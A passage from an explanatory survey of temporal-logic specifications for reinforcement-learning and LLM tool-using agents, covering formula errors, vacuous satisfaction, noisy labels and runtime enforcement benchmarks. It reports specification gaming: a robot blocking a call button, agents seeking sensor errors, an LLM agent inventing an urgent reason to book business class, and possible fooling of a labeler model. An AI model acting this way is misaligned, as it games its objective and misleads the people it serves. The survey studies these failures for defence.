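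Another mistake was to write G red U ¬red for a light that stays on and then goes off. This formula is true exactly when the light is off at step 0, because the second part of the "until" is then already true and the first part doesn't matter. Greenman and colleagues describe the formula as unsatisfiable, which isn't quite right.

### Does the formula guarantee what the designer wants?

A designer who reads every symbol correctly may still not see which behaviour a formula allows. Siu and colleagues tested this with 62 people, 13 of whom were familiar with formal methods. Each person looked at 30 situations in a simple game of capture the flag on a grid. For each one, they received an STL specification for the blue team and had to choose one of three answers:

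- Every plan that satisfies the specification wins the game.
- No plan can satisfy it.
- Some plan satisfies it but loses.

On average they chose correctly 45% of the time (standard deviation 20 percentage points), even though they earned money for each correct answer. Random guessing would give 33%. Half of the 60 specifications in the pool were valid, meaning they guaranteed a win, so always choosing the first answer would have scored about 50%.

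Participants usually recognised valid specifications, but they were wrong more often than right when a specification allowed the blue team to lose. Siu and colleagues suggest that people may look for one winning plan and stop when they find it. Accepting an invalid specification is the more dangerous error for a learning agent, because the designer approves a formula that permits failure.

Familiarity with formal methods helped a little, but participants who had it were about as confident when they were wrong as when they were right. Participants saw specifications as formulas, indented English or decision trees, with the form changing from question to question, but the form made no significant difference. They tended to prefer the English version but were no more accurate with it. So unfamiliar symbols can't be the whole problem. The harder part is thinking about all the trajectories that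 a specification allows.

The game was new to everyone, and an engineer who checks specifications for a living might do better. In *STL: Still Tricky Logic*, Hurley, Paleja and colleagues (2024) later tried to improve people's checking with active learning, a teaching method.

These experiments show that temporal logic is difficult to use correctly, but not whether it is easier than reward engineering, because none of them had a second group write or check rewards for the same tasks. One practical advantage of formulas is that a program can compare two of them by finding a trajectory that satisfies one and violates the other, and a person can then say whether that trajectory is acceptable. A discounted reward gives each trajectory a number rather than a pass or fail, so knowing that a single trajectory is acceptable doesn't show whether the numbers are right.

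### Translation by language models

A language model can write the formula from an English description, as in two early systems from 2023. nl2spec shows which fragment of the sentence each part of the formula came from, so the user can correct one part at a time. Lang2LTL, which is for robot navigation, replaces the places mentioned in a command with symbols, then translates the simplified sentence.

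A fair score for a translation has to test whether it is logically equivalent to the reference formula, meaning that both are true of exactly the same trajectories. Comparing the text is unreliable because ¬F hazard is equivalent to G ¬hazard, and G F up has a different meaning from F G up despite using the same symbols. Greenman and colleagues used a program to test equivalence for many of their participants' formulas. The test is only reliable if the reference formula is right and the English sentence has only one reasonable reading. In the first study, 18 of the students' answers in 2021 were correct for a reading that the researchers hadn't intended. For example, "Blue will turn on" could mean that the light is on at some point or that it changes from off to on.

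Danso, Hasan and colleagues (2026) put the main difficulty in the title of their evaluation of language models, *Syntax Is Easy, Semantics Is Hard*. A parser can check that a formula is well formed, but the formula alone doesn't show whether it matches what the user intended.

Prasad, Greenman and colleagues (2026), in *Eventually, Understanding*, propose a way for people to choose among a model's candidate formulas without reading any LTL. Their method takes two candidates, finds trajectories on which they disagree, and asks the user to classify those trajectories as acceptable or not. It drops candidates that conflict with the user's classifications and repeats until at most one is left. If none is left, it reports a problem.

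Suppose the two formulas in the table above are the candidates for the sentence about exactly one step. The method might show the user the trajectory on, off, on, off, off, …. A user who rejects this trajectory eliminates the wrong formula without knowing what X or U means.

Prasad and colleagues tried this method on people with essentially no knowledge of LTL, using candidate formulas that people had given as answers in the earlier studies. The median participant classified 8 trajectories when there were three candidates, 10 when there were seven, and 13 when there were nine. That is a modest effort, but the experiment tested how people choose between formulas, not how well a language model translates. The method can't supply the right formula if every candidate is wrong, and it may fail to rule out a wrong candidate if none of the trajectories shown reveals the error.

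### Learning a formula from examples

Another approach dispenses with the description. The user labels some trajectories as acceptable or unacceptable, and a program looks for a formula that is true of the first kind and false of the second. Neider and Gavran (2018) turned this search into a propositional satisfiability (SAT) problem, for which fast general-purpose solvers exist. Roy and Huang (2026), in *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries*, describe a version of the encoding for finite traces. For a formula of a given size, it has variables for:

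- which operator or proposition sits at each node of the formula's syntax tree
- which nodes are connected
- whether each subformula is true at each step of each example

Constraints enforce the truth conditions and require the whole formula to have the right value at step 0 of every example. If the solver finds a solution, the program reads the formula from it; otherwise, the program tries a larger formula size.

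The smallest formula that fits the examples is often not what the user means. Suppose a delivery robot must follow every pickup with a later delivery, with no other pickup in between. The user accepts a trace with a pickup at step 0 and a delivery at step 1, and rejects a one-step trace in which both happen at once. The smallest formula that fits both labels is ¬deliver, which only forbids a delivery at step 0.

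Roy and Huang therefore have the program choose further examples. It keeps a list of all formulas up to a certain size that fit the labels so far. It takes one as its hypothesis, picks a rival from the list, and searches for a trace on which they disagree. In their delivery example, the program at one point compares:

- hypothesis: G(pickup → F X deliver)
- rival: G(pickup → X(¬pickup U deliver))

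The program finds the trace "pickup, pickup, deliver". The hypothesis is true of this trace because a delivery comes after both pickups. The rival is false because the robot makes a second pickup before it delivers anything. The user rejects the trace, so the program drops the hypothesis and every other formula that is true of the trace, and the rival becomes the new hypothesis. If the user had accepted the trace, the program would have dropped the rival instead, so either answer removes at least one formula.

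The rival in this example is the right formula. The program returns it after 16 labels, including the first two, once it finds that every formula left on its list agrees with the rival on every trace. The program also uses a plain-English hint that every pickup needs a delivery. Without the hint, it needs 20 labels.

Roy and Huang tested the method on 36 target formulas, 20 with arbitrary traces and 16 in simulated environments where only feasible traces could occur. They ran the program five times per target, and it found an equivalent formula in all 180 runs. It needed an average of 16.2 labels for arbitrary traces and 12.5 in the environments. Both averages include an initial sample of ten.

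These results also show why scoring by text is misleading. With arbitrary traces, the program returned the target formula itself in 85 of 100 runs and an equivalent one in the other 15. In the environments, it returned the target in only 30 of 80 runs. In a taxi simulator, for example, the same traces satisfy "eventually deliver" and "eventually pick up, then eventually deliver", because the taxi can't deliver a passenger it hasn't picked up. In another environment, one formula could still hold where the other fails.

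Random examples are worse than well-chosen ones at exposing wrong formulas. In one variant of the method, the program compared its hypothesis with only three alternative formulas per round and stopped when none of them led to a new question. It sometimes ended with a wrong formula. Sixty random trajectories exposed all 44 wrong formulas on arbitrary traces but only 3 of 135 in the environments. The remaining wrong formulas disagreed with the target on very few random trajectories. These errors can still matter if an agent later trains on the formula, because a trained agent doesn't act at random and may learn to produce the trajectories on which the formula and the target disagree.

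The main limitation is that a program simulated the user and never made a mistake. A person who mislabels one trace would permanently remove the correct formula from the list. Using wrong hints to narrow the search also reduced the number of successful runs on arbitrary traces from 100 to between 58 and 74, depending on the type of hint. Every run still succeeded when wrong hints were used only to decide which rival formulas to try first.

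The formulas were also small. Roy and Huang measure size by counting operators and propositions, with a negated proposition counting as one. Their largest targets had size 7. The program was given the target's size to within one. For targets of size 7, it generated up to 5.1 million formulas and took about 8 seconds. Raising the size limit from 8 to 9 increased this to 31 million formulas and 70 seconds in a test run. By the same count, the warehouse requirement G F shelf ∧ G F dock ∧ G ¬hazard has size 10.

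### Refining a formula that is too coarse

A correct formula can still give the agent too little guidance. Suppose a formula requires a robot to enter the storage area and then return to the dock, but one corner of the storage area is a pit the robot can't leave. The formula is correct, because a robot that falls in never returns and so violates it. But an agent that learns the task in two stages may count entering the pit as a success in the first stage, even though falling in makes the second impossible.

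Ambadkar, Žikelić and Verma (2025), in *Automating the Refinement of Reinforcement Learning Specifications*, present AutoSpec, a program that looks for such problems and changes the specification. It works with SpectRL, a language for finite tasks that consist of reaching some regions while staying out of others, in sequence or as alternatives. Existing learning algorithms split a SpectRL task into stages and train a policy for each. If a stage succeeds too rarely, AutoSpec examines sample trajectories and tries several changes in turn. Ambadkar and colleagues built a small test for each kind of failure:

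| Change | Problem in the test | Success before | Success after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shrink the target region to the part that trajectories reached | Part of the target is a trap | 15% | 85% |
| Forbid areas where trajectories failed | The shortest path goes through a dangerous passage | 30% | 75% |
| Add a waypoint | The route is too long to learn in one piece | 20% | 90% |
| Start the stage only from places where the agent tends to succeed | The goal is out of reach from some places | 40% | 80% |

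If none of these changes is enough, AutoSpec looks for a detour through another region that the specification already mentions.

Every change AutoSpec makes to a specification either makes it stricter or leaves its meaning the same. Ambadkar and colleagues prove that any trajectory that satisfies the new specification also satisfies the old one, so AutoSpec can't make the agent succeed by relaxing the task. For the same reason, it can't correct a formula that forbids something the designer wanted. It also doesn't look for unwanted behaviour that the original formula allows, since it responds only to low success rates. The stricter version may rule out some good ways of doing the task, because AutoSpec bases its changes on sampled trajectories.

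In a larger test with 100 rooms and several alternative routes, AutoSpec raised the success rate from almost zero to about 60% when paired with DiRL, a learning algorithm that explores one stage thoroughly before moving on. With LSTS, an algorithm that spreads its effort over all the stages, the agent never completed some of them, so AutoSpec had no successful trajectories to learn from and could not refine the specification.

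## Can an agent satisfy the formula and still do the wrong thing?

Even if the designer has avoided the mistakes above and the formula means exactly what they think it means, the agent may satisfy it in a way nobody wanted. Once the agent has violated the formula, it may have no reason to limit the damage. If its sensors are wrong, their readings may satisfy the formula when its actual behavior does not.

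### Requests that never come

Suppose the warehouse has a call button, and the robot must answer every call:

G(call → F dock)

This formula is true of every trajectory without a call. Suppose one robot tries to answer all calls and succeeds with probability 0.95, while another parks in front of the button so that nobody can press it. The second robot's trajectory is "aisle, aisle, aisle, …", which contains no call, so it satisfies the formula with probability one. An agent that maximises the probability of satisfying the formula will therefore block the button.

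Engineers who verify hardware call this problem vacuous satisfaction. *Enhanced Vacuity Detection in Linear Temporal Logic* (Armoni, Fix and colleagues, 2003) quotes a verification group at IBM, which reported that typically 20% of specifications were satisfied vacuously during the first runs on a new design, and that this always pointed to a real problem in the design, the specification or the environment.

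The usual check replaces part of the formula so that the formula becomes harder to satisfy, then tests whether the system still satisfies it. A part that is under an even number of negations becomes "false", and one under an odd number becomes "true". Since call → F dock is short for ¬call ∨ F dock, there are two replacements to try:

- With "false" for dock, the formula becomes equivalent to G ¬call. The robot that blocks the button satisfies it.
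- With "true" for call, the formula becomes G F dock. A robot that keeps returning to the dock, whether or not anyone calls, satisfies it.

If the system satisfies either of the stricter formulas, the replaced part made no difference. In the first case, a single possible trajectory with a call would rule this out, so F call is known as a witness formula. The check takes about one extra model-checking run for each part of the formula.

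A person still has to judge the results. Blocking the button is clearly bad, but regular visits to the dock may be fine. Ben-David and Kupferman note in *A Framework for Ranking Vacuity Results* that users find some vacuity results highly informative and others meaningless.

In hardware verification, the design is fixed and vacuity is a symptom of someone's mistake, but a learning agent can arrive at a vacuous policy because that policy scores best. *Satisfaction Is Not Explanation* (2026) therefore proposes a measure of vacuity for policies, using formulas on finite traces. A simple version would compare how often people call when the robot is switched off and when it is running. A drop from 90% of episodes to 2% would be a reason to examine what the robot is doing.

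Adding F call to the objective is a poor remedy, because one call satisfies it and the robot can then block the button. It also gives a robot that can press the button itself a reason to do so.

Formulas that state assumptions about the environment have a similar weakness. *How to Handle Assumptions in Synthesis* (2014) gives this example, where r is a request and g is a grant:

(G F r ∧ G(r → X(¬r W g))) → G(r → X g)

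The part before the main arrow assumes that requests keep coming and that the environment never repeats a request before a grant. Under those assumptions, the system must grant every request at the next step. But a system that never grants anything also satisfies the formula. After the first request, the environment can either request again, which breaks the second assumption, or stay silent forever, which breaks the first. Either way, one assumption is false, so the whole formula is true.

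Forcing the assumptions about the environment to fail may be acceptable if the environment is an opponent, but it is bad if the environment is the rest of a larger system that the component should work with. *Low-Effort Specification Debugging and Analysis* (2014) describes a way to find the situations from which a controller can do this, so the engineer can see where the specification needs work.

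### Late success and side effects

F goal sets no limit on delay, and neither does G(call → F dock). A robot that visits the dock at steps 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on answers every call, but someone who calls just after step 1,048,576 waits over a million steps. A deadline or a discount prevents such delays, but has the side effects described earlier.

Anything the formula doesn't mention also has no effect on the score. Suppose a vase stands on the direct path to the shelf and the formula is F shelf. The robot can drive through the vase, breaking it, and arrive in two steps, or go round it and arrive in four. Both trajectories score 1, so the objective doesn't favour either route. Which one the robot learns then depends on the training method, and a discount close to 1 would favour the shorter route.

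Small differences in probability make this worse. If the direct route always succeeds and the detour succeeds with probability 0.999, the direct route ranks strictly higher under the objective, even though it breaks the vase. A separate reward for leaving things intact can't change that if it is only used to choose among the policies most likely to satisfy the formula.

The designer can add G ¬broken, where "broken" refers to the vase. This protects only the vase, so to prevent other damage the designer would have to think of every object the robot might damage and have a label for each. Rewards have the same weakness, since a reward for reaching the shelf does not penalize breaking the vase.

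### After the first violation

Once the robot has touched the wet patch, G ¬hazard is false whatever happens next. For any policy and any step t, we can split the satisfaction probability J into two cases:

J = P(no hazard up to t) × P(no hazard after t, given none up to t) + P(hazard up to t) × 0

The policy's behavior after a violation affects only the last term, which is always zero. Two policies that behave identically until the first slide therefore have the same J, even if one makes the robot leave the wet patch immediately and the other keeps it there forever.

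Once an agent has irreversibly violated one requirement, it has no incentive to satisfy any other requirement joined to it by "and". Under F shelf ∧ G ¬hazard (eventually reach the shelf and always avoid the hazard), a robot that has slid into the hazard once has no reason left to reach the shelf. Some training methods also end the episode at the first irreversible violation, so the agent gets no experience of what to do afterwards, and its behaviour there depends on how its network generalises.

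Planning researchers have responded by ranking violations. *Minimum-violation LTL Planning with Conflicting Specifications* (2013) takes an ordered list of formulas because they can conflict, for example when a car has to leave its lane to avoid a pedestrian. It also describes an earlier method for MDPs that gives each formula a reward and maximises the sum of the rewards, each weighted by the probability of satisfying its formula. *Probabilistic Planning with Prioritized Preferences over Temporal Logic Objectives* (2023) introduces a language for specifying a finite-trace goal and the user's preferences among its sub-goals.

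Here is how three possible scores treat a robot that has just slid for the first time:

| What the robot does next | F shelf ∧ G ¬hazard | 10 for G ¬hazard plus 1 for F shelf | Steps on the wet patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Returns to the dock and waits | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Tries again and reaches the shelf | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Slides twice more, then reaches the shelf | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| Waits on the wet patch forever | 0 | 0 | no limit |

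Rewarding the two formulas separately gives the robot a reason to reach the shelf after a slide, but not to avoid sliding again. Counting the steps on the wet patch instead gives it a reason to avoid sliding again, but not to reach the shelf.

A strict priority order between the formulas has odd results. If G ¬hazard comes first and F shelf second, the robot never leaves the dock, because every trip carries a risk. But if somebody pushes it onto the wet patch, the first formula is permanently violated and only the second still matters. The robot then keeps trying to reach the shelf, however often it slides.

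To get sensible behaviour both before and after a slide, the designer can penalise each step on the wet patch and reward reaching the shelf. Each attempt to move out fails with probability 0.1, so a robot that keeps trying slides an average of 0.1/0.9 = 1/9 times per delivery. It should go if the reward for a delivery is more than a ninth of the penalty for a slide. The designer has to choose the relative sizes of the reward and penalty, which is the reward engineering that LTL was supposed to avoid.

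Ranking whole formulas also takes more memory, since the agent must track each one separately. Three formulas whose automata have five states each can need 125 combinations of states.

### When the labels are wrong

The agent never sees whether it is actually at the dock. In *Reward Machines for Deep RL in Noisy and Uncertain Environments* (2024), the reward depends on the labelling function's output. If the labels are wrong, the agent maximises the probability that the labelled trajectory, rather than the actual one, satisfies the formula.

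Even rare errors matter over a long run. Suppose a camera has a 1% chance of producing a false "dock" label at each step, independently of the other steps. A robot that waits in the aisle gets at least one false label within 100 steps with probability 0.63, and within 1,000 steps with probability 0.99996. If it waits forever, the camera's labels satisfy F dock with probability 1, even though the robot never moves.

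For safety formulas, the effect is reversed. If the camera wrongly reports "hazard" at 1% of steps wherever the robot is, G ¬hazard eventually becomes false for every policy, so a careful robot and a reckless one both score 0.

Systematic errors are even more dangerous, because an agent can learn to seek them out. If a poster in the aisle always looks like the dock on camera, the agent can satisfy the formula by driving to the poster, which is probably quicker than driving to the dock.

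*Learning Robust Reward Machines from Noisy Labels* (2024) calls the assumption of perfect labels unrealistic because robot sensors are seldom perfect. Its method learns the reward machine from noisy propositions, using a program that infers logical rules from unreliable examples. *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* (2026) also distinguishes noisy labels from perfect ones and defines rewards over beliefs about the machine's state. In the delivery task, a robot that is 80% sure it has visited the shelf would assign probability 0.8 to the machine's "loaded" state and 0.2 to "empty". Its expected reward at the dock would then be 0.8, whereas it would be either 0 or 1 if every label were treated as correct.

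### Learning labels from images

An agent can also learn the labels. Pannacci, Fanti and colleagues (2026) trained agents that received an image and a formula but no labels in *Grounding LTL Tasks in Sub-Symbolic RL Environments for Zero-Shot Generalization*. One neural network, the grounder, predicts which proposition holds in the image. The system uses the prediction to update the formula, as LTL2Action does, and another network chooses the action.

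The only feedback is a reward of 1 when the trajectory has definitely satisfied the formula and −1 when it has definitely violated it. To train the grounder, the method runs a probabilistic version of the formula's automaton. If the grounder gives an image a 70% chance of showing the robot at an egg, the automaton moves to "egg found" with probability 0.7. At the end, the method adjusts the grounder to reduce the difference between the automaton's predicted rewards and the actual ones.

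A single task may not be enough to identify the labels. For F egg ∧ F pickaxe, a grounder that consistently swaps eggs and pickaxes predicts the same rewards as a correct one. Researchers call such solutions reasoning shortcuts. To rule them out, Pannacci and colleagues trained on a varied set of 10,000 formulas.

The agents were tested in a grid world and in FlatWorld, a plane with coloured zones. In "ordered" tasks, the agent had to complete several sequences, and in "avoidance" tasks it also had to avoid something throughout. The table gives average returns on a scale from −1 (worst possible) to 1 (best possible). The last column gives results for an earlier method by Kuo and colleagues (2020), which also works without labels.

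| Tasks | Learned labels | True labels | Earlier method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid, ordered | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.951 |
| Grid, avoidance | 0.990 | 0.992 | 0.031 |
| Grid, avoidance, longer sequences | 0.767 | 0.745 | −0.016 |
| FlatWorld, ordered | 0.999 | 0.999 | 0.903 |
| FlatWorld, ordered, more sequences | 0.930 | 0.983 | 0.138 |
| FlatWorld, avoidance | −0.008 | 0.002 | −0.012 |

In most tests, agents did nearly as well with learned labels as with true ones. Performance dropped most clearly on FlatWorld tasks with more sequences than in training. The grounder was over 95% accurate there, but it was less reliable at distinguishing positions just inside a zone from those just outside. On FlatWorld avoidance tasks, agents failed even with the true labels, so the grounder can't have been the main problem.

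The study doesn't show that an agent can be trusted to judge its own success. The simulator calculated rewards from the true labels, so an agent that mistook a poster for the dock would have earned no reward for it. On a real robot, someone would have to provide reliable labels during training. The tests also assumed that exactly one proposition holds at each step and that every proposition refers to the agent's location.

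### Temporal rules for language-model agents

Since 2025, researchers have applied temporal rules to agents built on large language models. Such an agent completes a task by calling tools, which are programs that do things like search a database or book a flight. Its trajectory is the finite list of calls and their results, and the propositions describe those calls.

Anand, Chatzi and colleagues (2026), in *MENTOR*, give an example with a company's travel rules. In simplified form, three of their formulas for one route are:

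- ¬book W distance_checked: the agent makes no booking before it has checked the distance.
- G(short → G ¬book_flight): if the distance turns out to be below 500 km, it never books a flight.
- F booked_ok: a booking eventually succeeds.

An agent that checks the distance and then stops satisfies the first two. In practice, Anand and colleagues found that agents without such checks often never booked anything. Others invented an urgent reason to book business class and then tried to book it.

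Some propositions can be read directly from a call's name and arguments, but the user's request and many tool results are ordinary text. MENTOR uses a second language model, the labeler, to turn this text into fixed categories such as "500 km or more". Before the agent's first call, the labeler also records whether the user gave an urgent reason in the request, so the agent can't supply one later.

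An agent can satisfy a formula and still do the wrong thing if a proposition checks too little. In *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*, Kamath, Zhang and colleagues (2025) require a customer-service agent to identify the user before opening an order. Their rule checks that the agent called the identification tool, that the tool found a user, and that the order belongs to that user, because the call alone may have failed or identified somebody else. They write the rule in their own language, which they translate into first-order logic rather than LTL.

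Both systems check each call before it takes effect. MENTOR blocks calls after which the agent could no longer comply, suggests a useful next call, and normally refuses to let the agent finish while a duty is open. Anand and colleagues ran every task five times and counted it as a success only if all five runs succeeded. These are the results for two commercial models on their own benchmark, MANTRA:

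| Domain | GPT-5.4 mini alone | With MENTOR | Claude Haiku 4.5 alone | With MENTOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operations | 62% | 77% | 64% | 72% |
| Sneaky Sasquatch | 49% | 63% | 58% | 72% |
| Retail | 21% | 40% | 23% | 26% |
| Airline | 34% | 61% | 55% | 64% |

All eight figures rose, but some of the smaller gains may be due to chance, since each domain has only 43 to 57 tasks and the standard errors are 5 to 8 percentage points. The main results exclude a third-party benchmark, SOP-Bench, because its evaluator ignored the arguments of tool calls and so accepted some incorrect runs.

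Kamath and colleagues report that the share of Claude Sonnet 4.5 runs that followed the rules rose from 77.4% to 100%. The share that also completed the task rose only from 71.8% to 75.2%, so about a quarter of the runs followed every rule without completing the task.

Elkoussy and Perez (2026), in *AgentLTL*, also used formulas for training. They scored each run by the weighted share of rules it satisfied, and this score made up half the reward for training a small model, Qwen3-4B. On 360 test tasks, the model's average score rose from 0.56 to 0.78, and its share of correct answers rose from 13% to 57%. The other half of the reward was for correct answers and for resembling a reference solution, so the gains can't be attributed to the formulas alone. They trained only one model, and the tools did simple arithmetic.

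The same paper contains a clear case of vacuity. In a separate test, agents answered questions about code, and one rule required every name or number in the answer to appear in an earlier tool result. An answer with no names or numbers satisfies this rule automatically. When the prompt told Gemma-4-31B to rely only on retrieved evidence or refuse, the share of answers that were correct and satisfied the rule rose from 0% to 3.4%. The share that satisfied the rule but were incorrect rose from 1.6% to 9.7%, mostly because of refusals.

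Another recent system, *VIGIL* (2026), uses a logic solver to check temporal rules for packaged agent skills. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Kekatos, Basagiannis and colleagues, 2026) studies after-the-fact checks on runs from two existing benchmarks. The evidence as a whole is still thin, since it comes from benchmarks and the results above don't test whether an agent trained against a language-model labeler would learn to fool it.

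Enforcement can also do harm. Elkoussy and Perez tried a version that ended the run after repeated violations, and three of the seven models they tested scored lower than with no enforcement. They warn that stopping halfway through a procedure can leave a system in an inconsistent state. For example, if the check stops an agent after it has cancelled a customer's old flight but before it books the new one, the customer has no flight even though the agent has broken no further rules.
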